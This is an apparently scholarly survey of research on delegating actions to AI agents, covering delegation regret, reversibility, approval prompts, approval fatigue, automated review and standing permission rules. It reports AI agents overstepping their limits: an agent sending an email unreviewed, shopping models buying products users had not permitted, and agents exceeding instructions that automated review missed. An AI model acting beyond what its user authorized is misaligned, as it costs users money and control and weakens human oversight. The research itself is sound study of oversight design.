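Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" to mean regret that an agent acted without authorization, even though it did the work well. They arrived at the idea while sorting the students' comments, in which students often approved of the email but were uncomfortable that the agent had sent it. One student thought it was risky to let OpenClaw send the message unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided."

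The researchers distinguish delegation regret from two older ideas. A user with delegation regret understands the action and thinks the agent did it competently, but still wishes it had asked. In a trust violation, the system gets something wrong. In an automation surprise, a term from research on aircraft cockpits, the operator does not understand what the system has done or why.

One participant, P18, had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written. Even so, P18 wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" until a person had reviewed them, because there might have been context to add or leave out.

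This case doesn't fit the definition neatly because the agent did what P18 had asked. P18 had authorized sending an email, as a standing rule does, but could not have authorized the particular text before it was written. A permission prompt would have let P18 approve the text itself. P18's reason also has more to do with quality than with authority, since a preview would have been a chance to improve the message. The checking formula treats that as the ordinary benefit of a review. The study did not test whether P18 would have wanted to see the email even if it were certain to be perfect, which would be evidence that P18 valued the final say for its own sake.

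The students did not rate their regret. The researchers inferred it when a student judged the work successful but objected to the action. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, 3.70, so some students were probably unhappy with the message itself. Others may have rated it lower because it was sent without their seeing it.

The schedule task is a clearer example of an action nobody requested. OpenClaw gave students their schedule in the chat and also saved it as a file, which surprised 8 of the 20. Yet the average wish for approval in that task was only 2.55. An unrequested file that the student could delete, and that nobody else would see, caused much less concern than an email the student had asked for. This suggests that lack of authorization was not the only source of concern.

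Afterwards, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. None ruled out using it in future, but 9 would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. The most common request, from 15 students, was for better previews before actions.

### Does irreversibility matter more than stakes?

Pochampally and colleagues argue that students appeared to withdraw their trust because an action was both irreversible and visible to outsiders, not because of its stakes alone. Their main evidence is the contrast between the email and the submission check. The check had higher stakes, but students' average score for wanting to approve it was 2.40, the lowest of any task.

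But in the submission check, the agent only identified the final version of an assignment and looked for missing materials. The researchers label the task irreversible, presumably because a student cannot take back a wrong submission. However, the student, not the agent, would have submitted the assignment, and could have opened the file first. By the same reasoning, comparing internship offers would be irreversible too, since accepting one may mean losing the others.

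The study therefore included only one irreversible action by the agent, which was also the only one that reached another person. Students may have reacted to its permanence, its visibility, the embarrassment of a bad email to a professor, or the agent acting instead of advising. The last possibility would fit the pricing experiment, in which people were much more willing to take an algorithm's recommendations than to let it set prices.

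Pochampally and colleagues accept that the two tasks differ in several ways, and claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction to the email. Even that claim applies only to advice that a student can check before using it, so we can't infer from the study how students would treat an agent that submitted the assignment by itself. The stakes were also hypothetical, because nobody's grade depended on the file.

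Some evidence suggests that stakes do matter. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, respondents prioritized keeping their sense of agency more when a task seemed riskier. "Risk" may cover how likely an accident is and how permanent the damage would be, as well as how serious it is, so this doesn't isolate stakes either. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about risk and whether they could undo an action.

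### An experiment that would separate the causes

Pochampally and colleagues call for a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the properties under study. They would vary reversibility and external visibility and hold stakes constant. Varying stakes as well would test whether irreversibility really matters more. A researcher could do this with a single action, deleting a file, by changing three details:

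- The agent either moves the file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.
- The file is either in the user's own folder or in one that her project group also uses.
- The file is either an outdated draft or the only copy of a finished report.

This gives eight versions, which participants would see in random order. The agent, the instruction and the quality of the agent's work would stay the same in all of them. Each request for approval should take a little of the participant's time or money, so that having the agent ask every time has a drawback.

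The three explanations predict different results. If people respond only to permanence, they will ask to approve every permanent deletion, even of a worthless draft. If they follow the checking formula, permanence will matter a great deal for the report and hardly at all for the draft. If they dislike being seen to make a mistake, they will want to approve moving even an old draft to the Trash when the folder is shared. Comparing two tasks, such as the email and the submission check, cannot distinguish these patterns because it can't show whether the effect of one property depends on another.

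The design would work less well for messages than for files, which a group can restore. Once a professor has read an email, the user cannot undo that, so visibility is a large part of what makes sending a message irreversible. A researcher could still compare an email that the user can recall before anyone opens it with one that arrives immediately.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), which shares a first author with the student study, is the nearest existing test. It contains 156 short scenarios, most of them in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves a thumbnail image to the Trash or deletes it permanently. Reversibility, stakes, visibility and scope (whether the user asked for the action at all) each have 12 pairs. But the subjects were ten language models, and people took part mainly as a reference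 group of three computer science students, who labelled what the agent should do.

The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. Who could see the action had almost no effect on most models. These results do not show which property matters more, even for models, because in 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility, something else changed too, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally removed those pairs, the effect of stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

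The three students' labels are more informative about overreach. The students approved of the agent acting in 81% of their judgments when the user had requested the action and in 53% when the user had asked for something narrower. In 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, at least two of the three still thought the agent should go ahead. This fits poorly with the strong objections to OpenClaw's email. But the students were judging brief stories about somebody else's files and calendar, and people may be more tolerant when the agent isn't writing in their name.

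### How far an agent may go with a purchase

Shopping is a convenient test of delegation because a purchase happens in steps, and the agent can stop at any of them. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) distinguish five steps in *Preference Is Not Permission*.

1. The agent recommends a product.
2. It puts the product on a shortlist.
3. It places the product in the shopping cart.
4. It goes to the checkout.
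5. It buys the product.

The first two steps only give advice. The researchers count the third as the point where an agent starts to commit its user, although the user can empty a cart in seconds and loses no money until the fifth. They tested sixteen language models, which could take one of these steps, look for more information, ask the user, or stop.

Fifteen annotators read descriptions of a shopper, a product and the terms of sale, and imagined being that shopper. They then chose a limit on what the agent could do: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. The shoppers' concerns, such as fit or noise, came from real reviews of clothing and hotels.

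Shimizu and colleagues began with a version in which everything was favourable. The product suited the shopper's taste, the description settled her main concern, the price was well within her limit, and she could return the item or cancel the booking. They then changed one detail, or sometimes several, at a time, which produced 270 cases in all.

Even in the favourable version, annotators allowed an automatic purchase in only 26 of 63 judgments (41%). They wanted to confirm first in 33 and would not have bought the product in 4. When the product was a poor match for the shopper's taste, they still allowed an automatic purchase in 29% of judgments, wanted to confirm first in 47% and ruled out buying in 24%.

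Liking a product is a weak guide to whether people will let the agent buy it without asking. A good match raised the share of automatic purchases by about 12 percentage points, but with only about 60 judgments in each version, that difference could be due to chance. Outright refusals fell more clearly, from 24% to 6%. Taste seems to affect whether people want the product more than whether they want the agent to ask first.

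People responded most consistently to reversibility. When the sale was final, nearly everyone chose to confirm first, and two annotators judging the same case agreed 71% of the time. They agreed 34% of the time about poorly matched products and 35% about a suspiciously cheap product from an unrated seller. This is better evidence than the email task that people react to irreversibility itself, because the product, price and shopper stayed the same.

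This does not show that irreversibility matters more than stakes, because agreement measures how alike people's answers are, not how far a change in either shifts those answers. The closest measure of stakes was price, which never exceeded the limit the shopper had set for automatic purchases, so no case involved an alarming loss.

Annotators also set different limits for different products. They allowed automatic purchases in 50% of judgments about hotels but only 25% of those about clothing. Shimizu and colleagues could partly predict each person's limits from that person's other answers. In one test, their statistical model was right 82% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the person's most common answer. But for the one annotator who had judged every case, a model trained on clothing decisions predicted hotel decisions poorly, and vice versa, so a standing rule that suits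 a user's clothes shopping may not suit their travel.

No money changed hands, and the annotators were acting out someone else's preferences. They came from the researchers' professional and academic network, and two were or later became members of the research team. Excluding those two hardly changed the result for the favourable version, in which annotators withheld permission in 56% of the remaining judgments. At least one survey has asked the public directly about purchases they could return.

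The models were less careful than the annotators. When a person had withheld permission for an automatic purchase, the models still bought the product in 39% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. They held back from 92% of non-returnable clothing purchases when the user told them to ask whenever in doubt, but from 17% when she told them not to bother checking with her. Someone who says "don't bother checking" has arguably accepted final sales, but she may have been thinking only of ordinary purchases, so it is safer to state any exception.

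### Reversibility as a matter of degree

Most of these studies treat an action as either reversible or not. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) started with three grades for actions in mobile apps and found them too crude. After workshops with 12 specialists in AI and interface design, they settled on five grades.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| One step undoes the action at once | Switching dark mode off again |
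| Undoing takes several steps | Restoring a deleted account after proving ownership |
| Undoing takes several steps within a time limit | Retracting a message within two minutes |
| Difficulty depends on the stage | Cancelling an order before it ships, or returning it afterwards |
| Undoing requires outside help | Asking customer service to restore an account |

A separate category covers what remains after the user undoes an action. The app may return to exactly its earlier state, keep a trace such as an editing history, or produce new effects such as a cancellation email. This category and the previous one are two of 10 general categories of impact, which the researchers divide into 35 specific ones. Others cover effects on the user, effects on other people, and whether the user can easily tell that the action worked. For example, if an agent tries to turn off a garden sprinkler remotely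 and the command fails, the owner may not find out until the water bill arrives.

How fully an action can be undone depends on details such as the terms of a refund. TinyFish's *what rollback doesnt return* gives the example of air fares that a buyer can cancel without penalty for a full day, whatever they cost, provided the departure is more than a week away. A ticket costing thousands may be easier to undo than a sent email. But these terms would not help a traveller leaving tomorrow, and a refund would not restore the booking that her agent gave up to buy the new ticket.

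Gmail lets users unsend a message for up to 30 seconds by delaying delivery, according to TinyFish. Outlook can recall a message only within the sender's own organization, and it cannot remove forwarded copies or screenshots. Deleting a file is much easier to reverse, since its owner has a month to notice the mistake and restore it from the Trash. But restoring the file doesn't recover the time a colleague may have spent rewriting it because she thought it was gone.

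An action that can be undone only briefly may be irreversible for practical purposes, as the checking formula shows. If the traveller looks at her messages every ten minutes and her agent sends an email at a random moment, she has a 5% chance of looking within the 30 seconds allowed for undoing it. With the earlier figures for a careful reviewer and a $500 error, reviewing the email before it is sent saves $7.60, almost as much as the $8.00 saved when nothing can be undone.

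Zhang and colleagues also asked how much control people wanted over particular actions. Fifteen participants recorded actions in common apps that they thought users would be uncomfortable leaving to an AI, and trained annotators then sorted 209 of these. The annotators would let an agent carry out 27% without confirmation. For 49%, they would want to confirm the action or see a summary first. They would insist on doing the remaining 24% themselves, including permanently deleting an account. The percentages are a poor guide to phone use in general, because participants were looking for risky actions. Zhang and colleagues also did not report how reversibility affected the annotators' choices, so the results don't show which properties of an action make people want control.

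Annotators often disagreed about reversibility. The first two people to judge an action chose the same reversibility grade only 55.5% of the time, but the same level of control 95% of the time. Part of the gap may be because there were five grades of reversibility and only three levels of control. Still, people seem to find it easier to say whether they want to be asked than how hard an action would be to undo.

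This is a problem for rules that depend on reversibility. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising agents in which a second model decides when a person must approve an action. Under its instructions, this model should require approval if the action could be irreversible, take complex steps to undo, or significantly affect other people, among other criteria. Any one of these is enough, so the rule covers more than the combination of irreversibility and visibility that Pochampally and colleagues emphasise.

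The models that Zhang and colleagues tested, which included GPT-4, matched the annotators' grade of reversibility between 47% and 67% of the time. Those models are now old and newer ones probably do better, but accuracy is hard to define when people disagree about the right answer. The same problem affects estimates, based on usage records, of how many agent actions are irreversible. An agent told to ask before doing anything irreversible may interrupt the user about a refundable ticket but send an email without asking, because it treats a 30-second delay before sending as a way to undo it.

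## Experiments on approval prompts and approval fatigue

An agent that asks permission for the right actions protects its user only if she reads the requests. The value of her review depends on her catch rate, which is how often she catches a dangerous request. Researchers can measure this by placing a dangerous request among ordinary ones. They worry about approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts as the prompts repeat. Security researchers found the same problem with warnings long before AI agents existed.

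### Earlier research on warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response as a stimulus repeats. Early laboratory studies found that people disregarded browsers' warnings about unsafe sites, but most of these studies only inferred that habituation was the cause, according to a review in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In one, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Before installing an app, Android phones showed a list of what the app could access, such as the camera or text messages. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of people paid attention to this list, both in a survey of 308 users and in a laboratory study of 25. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. But Felt and colleagues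 measured each person once, so attention may have been low from the start rather than falling with repetition.

Later experiments tested repetition directly. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), had people answer the same pop-up message repeatedly and then changed its text. With more repetition, the share who responded to the change fell to a third. Vance and colleagues followed 102 students who installed apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks, from an app store the researchers had secretly built. The students saw about five permission warnings a day and had instructions to refuse any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. At first they refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%.

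### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar test of permission prompts for a programming agent. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of its automated review on the same commands.

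The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that automated review had allowed. The remaining cells of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
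| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the model to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, barely more than the model alone. Testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were a poor backup.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The rate for automated review stayed flat.

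At a catch rate of 13.6%, the 33-cent review in the earlier worked example would save $1.36 on an irreversible action and about 15 cents on a reversible one, so only the irreversible action would be worth reviewing. But clicking "allow" after two seconds takes less than two cents' worth of time, so even a poor check may be worth having if nobody treats it as a serious safeguard.

### How much the study proves

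Anthropic sells the agent, and it published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance, but its size depends on which commands the company chose, and the article gives no examples. On his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but noted that automated review still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the related claim that automated review stops attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

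The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little reason to fear a bad command. The paid study would not have let them destroy anything important, and some may have assumed this. The students in the phone experiment were using their own devices, and even those whose warnings never changed refused 55% of the dangerous apps after three weeks. But they had also passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups is due to having something to lose. Being in a study could also have the opposite effect, since people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than they would be at their own desks.

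The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret than the overall rate. Anthropic says the command appeared "partway through" a session but does not say whether its timing was random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, or they may have had longer tasks and wanted to finish. The dangerous commands probably didn't get harder to recognise, because automated review caught as many late in a session as early.

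Reviewers also can't be judged by their catch rate alone, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the model refused safe commands in this study. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from its employees' work, Anthropic found that automated review wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If that rate still applies and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, automated review would block about four safe actions for every dangerous one it caught. That may be acceptable, because a wrongly blocked agent can usually find another way to do the work.

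Finally, a planted command tests whether a reviewer recognises danger, but whether an action is overreach often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic's earlier test included 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond its instructions, and automated review missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found automated review less reliable on ambiguous requests than Anthropic had reported.

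A user has an advantage over the testers because she knows what she wanted. If she asked the agent to clean up old branches, she knows whether she meant the shared copies. The study therefore shows that people who click through someone else's work miss most of the obvious dangers, but it is weaker evidence about how well they would protect their own. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

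### Why people say yes so quickly

Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had maintained that performance, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%, so changes in attention during the session explain only a small part of the failure. People can approve a request quickly because they are tired, because they have learned to expect safe requests, or because they don't understand the command, and each cause requires a different design.

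A tired user would make more mistakes on any task, however unfamiliar the prompt looked, and would do better after a rest. If tiredness is the main cause of approval fatigue, an agent should ask fewer questions, save them for natural breaks in the work, and avoid asking important ones at the end of a long session. Longer warnings would probably make the problem worse.

The earlier research suggests that tiredness does not fully explain approval fatigue. The students' refusal rate fell over three weeks, even though five warnings a day are not exhausting. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Fog of Warnings* (2019). They had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After most pictures, participants had to click "continue" on a small notice that showed their score. A browser warning appeared either after the first picture, before they had seen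 any notices, or after the fifteenth.

When the warning closely resembled the notices, the odds that people would click through it were 2.6 times higher after the fifteenth picture than after the first, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 25% to 46%. For two messages that looked quite different, the odds didn't change significantly. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning and responded to it about as quickly after fifteen pictures as after one, which suggests that they weren't tired. But the task took only about five minutes, so the experiment doesn't rule out tiredness after an afternoon of prompts.

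One explanation for quick approvals is that earlier requests were safe, so people expect the next one to be safe too. This expectation may be an unthinking habit or a reasonable conclusion from the agent's record. The Batman experiment shows that people can become used to a warning they have never seen by dismissing other messages that look like it, so the testers may have formed the expectation over years of clicking "OK" before the session began.

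It is hard to tell from people's behaviour whether they approve an agent's work out of habit or justified trust. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

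Yu and colleagues favour habituation, partly because they think reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it as closely as before. The theory of checking predicts that such reviewers would inspect it less closely, because close inspection is worth less when errors are rarer. Reviewers may also have commented less because they approved more, since a reviewer who finds nothing to change has less to write. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality directly and accept that the agents may have improved, so their results show that reviewers changed their behaviour but not that they were wrong to do so.

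If expectation is the main cause, showing fewer prompts helps only if a larger share of the remaining ones should be refused. A user who sees ten safe requests a day instead of a hundred still learns to approve them. Designers can also change how prompts look, which slowed the decline in the phone experiment but did not stop it. Making only the dangerous prompts look different should work better, but the software must be able to identify them, and if it can, it could often block the action itself.

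Another option is to make the user respond to the important part of the prompt. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text, and neither lost its effect with repetition. An agent could make the traveller type the client's name before it sends an email. She would find this tiresome forty times a day, so it suits rare, serious actions.

If a user has approved the same kind of action twenty times, a product might offer her a standing rule that allows it, or create one without asking her. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating those approvals as a preference, since she may have clicked out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with her work.

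Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may not be able to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that uninformative approval prompts were a factor in 31. Prompts typically show a command instead of what it will do to the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

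People may not notice that they have misunderstood. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that it was secure. The Anthropic testers' expertise therefore matters, because a software tester who rarely uses command-line tools might miss a threat that an experienced programmer would see at once. The article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption reproduced by Willison calls them developers.

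Poor understanding could explain why testers missed so much at the start, but it can't easily explain why they got worse, because a command is no harder to understand at the fiftieth prompt than at the first. If poor understanding is the main cause, rest and unusual colours will do little. The prompt should describe the effect in plain words, such as "permanently deletes 214 files, including 3 that you changed today". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action. The description must not come from the agent's own account of its plan, because an agent that has mistaken a shared folder for a test copy will describe it as a test copy.

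### An experiment that would tell them apart

Anthropic's design needs only a few changes to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to six groups. All the groups would do the same kind of coding work and see the same dangerous action, but they would differ in what comes before the approval prompt and how the prompt describes the action.

| What comes before the dangerous prompt | Prompt shows the command | Prompt describes the effect |
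|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it is the first prompt | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| An hour of work and 60 questions about the code, but no permission prompts | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| An hour of work and 60 safe permission prompts | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The questions about the code should take as much effort as the permission prompts, so that groups 3 to 6 are about equally tired when the dangerous prompt appears. If tiredness is the cause, groups 3 and 5 should do worse than group 1 by about the same amount. If people learn during the session that requests are safe, group 5 should do worse than group 3. If people can't understand commands, group 2 should do much better than group 1, even though both are rested and have seen no earlier prompts.

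The causes may also combine. A plain description might help at the start of a session but make no difference after 60 safe prompts, because people have stopped reading. Clearer wording would then be useful only in products that rarely require approval.

About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 17% versus 5%, so the whole experiment would need fewer people than Anthropic hired. Detecting smaller differences or testing combinations of causes would require more people. Each session should also include a safe command that looks alarming, to show whether a design makes people more discerning or only more likely to refuse. Researchers could give participants something to lose by having them work on copies of their own projects and deducting part of a bonus each time they approve a dangerous command or refuse a safe one.

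## Experiments on alternatives to approving every action

If people miss most dangerous requests when an agent asks for approval of every action, designers can try making it ask less often. They can use standing rules or automated review, predict the user's answers from her earlier ones, or have the agent ask only at a few points in the task. All these designs still need something from the user, and they fail in different places.

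### One simulated day, three kinds of supervision

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three designs with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Participants supervised a scripted assistant through an imaginary day of email, a trip to the airport and evening tidying up. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

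One group approved or denied every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model had decided beforehand which actions to allow and which to pass to the person. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing allow, ask or never for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In that group, five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

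| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan estimates that they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action (margin of error 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in those two comparison groups (94% and 97%), so the groups did not block more overreach simply by refusing everything.

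The figure for automated review mostly reflects how the people behaved, and is little evidence of how well the model works. The model could only allow an action or pass it on, and it passed on all seven overreach actions, so the experiment did not test how well it would block them. It also passed on three required actions, including the airport ride, so blocking everything it was unsure about would have stopped all the overreach but left the user without a ride. The model judged each action only once, and that decision applied to every participant, so we can't tell how consistently it would sort requests in live use.

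### What happened to the rules

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so the rules settled few decisions in advance. Of the 245 overreach actions that the 35 participants faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered requests for approval, and participants approved 133 of them.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when asked.

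| Overreach action | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
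| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People with standing rules approved each of these actions more often than the other groups did. Some of the difference arises because those most opposed to an action could set "never" and so weren't asked about it. That can't explain all of it, because even if everyone whose rule settled an action automatically would have refused it when asked, the group would still have approved 54% (133 of 245), compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action.

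The number of requests doesn't explain it either, because the automated-review group received about as many. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so both of the following explanations are guesses. People who had just set up rules may have felt that the dangerous cases were already covered. Or the setup screen may have made spending and publishing seem normal by listing them as things the assistant does.

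Participants had sensible reasons to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride as well as the lounge pass, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions in total. A spending limit would not have separated the purchases either, because the ride cost $35 and any limit high enough to allow it would also have allowed the insurance and the pass. The purchases differed in whether the user had requested them, which a rule about a kind of action cannot capture.

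It is harder to explain why 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information. Both actions of this kind were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate. If those 23 had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 53% of overreach instead of 40%. They could not have known when they set the rule that both actions would be overreach. Still, people often avoided committing to a firm rule even when their preferences seemed clear. Before the session, participants had answered two example questions about each kind of action. In 22 cases a participant answered "never" twice or "do it automatically" twice, and only 11 of those cases led to the matching rule.

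Participants also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a type they had earlier said the assistant should never do. They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, or they may have found it easier to refuse an abstract action than one the assistant had just proposed. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, and those with the weakest protection felt no less so. People in the forecasting experiments were also content with control that did little to correct errors.

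Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions an "ask" rule will send to them for approval, and offering a narrower rule once a pattern emerges, such as one that allows messages to one recipient. For reversible actions, the agent could start a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

Standing rules should save more time over a longer period. Participants who used them spent about 31 seconds setting the rules and 98 seconds answering requests, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved every action. If those figures held, rules would save about 44 seconds on each later day, when they would already be set. The measured saving on the first day was 13 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

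### How far to trust the comparison

Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone to even out the numbers, and these later recruits might have differed from the rest. Excluding them left 94 people, only 16 of them in the standing-rules group. The result was similar in this smaller sample, where the standing-rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved each action.

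Participants had no money or files at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing rules made people more permissive. Developers who maintain their own rules for a coding agent may use them quite differently than the participants did, and their accounts come from interviews.

A real product could also put actions in the wrong category, an error this experiment excluded because Yan categorized each action by hand. In practice, software must work out, for example, that a tool with a technical name spends money. In a separate test, a language model categorized 120 tools from their descriptions. Using its categories, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the share of missed tools to 11% but raised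 unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions.

### Why people refused more here than in the test with dangerous commands

Participants asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overreach, whereas the 1,053 testers hired by Anthropic refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Both groups had to answer a request for each action, but the conditions were much easier in the simulated day.

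First, there were only 18 requests, and seven of them were overreach. The earliest overreach came as the third or sixth action, before anyone could get used to safe requests. The testers, by contrast, met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. But this explains only part of the gap, since the testers refused only about 17% of the time even early in their sessions.

The wording probably mattered more. Participants read descriptions such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", with the relevant recipient, amount or data spelled out, and saw the technical name only if they clicked for it, whereas the testers saw commands. Supervising was also the participants' only task. They had no code to finish, and their instructions told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". They took about eight seconds per request.

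Participants may also have been on guard, because before the session they were asked whether an assistant should buy an optional add-on, post a public update, permanently delete an old record, look through financial accounts or read private messages when nobody had asked it to. These questions covered six of the seven overreach actions. The seventh was the call to the airport, which 88% of the first group approved, while no other action got above 35%. The call may have seemed helpful, but if the questions did put people on guard, 59.6% is too high an estimate of what users would catch at home.

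The two studies also count different things. Approving a dangerous command is clearly a mistake. Yan counts travel insurance as overreach because the user had not asked for it, but a participant who wants the insurance makes no mistake by accepting it. Some of the "failures" in the simulated day may therefore be people agreeing to a good suggestion, and some of the refusals may reflect personal preference.

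### Predicting what the user would allow

If people prefer not to commit themselves, software could infer their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for access to personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share data with a tool, such as a social security number with a tax program. They could choose to share always, share this once, refuse this once or never share.

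Their answers depended heavily on context. They chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment and 22% of those about finance. Answers also varied within a subject. For travel, they chose it for 33% of requests from a booking tool but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch things like passport scans. A single rule for "travel data" would therefore cover requests that people treat differently.

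In five of the questions, the assistant made the mistake of also asking for data it did not need. In those questions, 74.4% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 82.8% in the questions without a mistake. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once was 78.8%, compared with 68% without a mistake. Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant access when an agent makes mistakes.

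The second result is stronger evidence than the first. Only a quarter of the questions contained a mistake, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share" on those questions, and some would have failed to choose it for that reason alone. Fewer chances should also have made "never share" rarer, but more people chose it. Even so, they may just have been refusing the unnecessary item, which is correct and need not mean they trusted the assistant less. A study could show a loss of trust only by finding that people also became stricter about later, reasonable requests.

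Many participants missed the mistakes. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they thought it was not. Nearly all of them (97%) at least once shared something the task did not require.

Wu and colleagues then built a program to predict each person's choices. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, details such as age and attitude to privacy, and the choices of people who had answered similarly. The program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, rising to 94.4% for the quarter of requests where it was most confident. A version that decided only those requests would still leave the other three quarters to the user.

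Since 69% of the decisions were to share, a program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69% of the time. The prediction program was right 66.9% of the time when it had no record of the person's earlier decisions. With the person's decisions from just one to four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

The researchers also tested the program only on decisions where people had made up their minds. They discarded every answer that applied "this once", which was more than half of them. The discarded answers are probably the hardest cases, and they would correspond to the "ask" rules that dominated the simulated day. Among the remaining decisions, the program would have shared data in 15% of the cases where the person had said never. It did worst on sensitive items that people disagree about, such as payment details, where it was right 59% of the time. For one participant,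 who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others, it was right 49% of the time.

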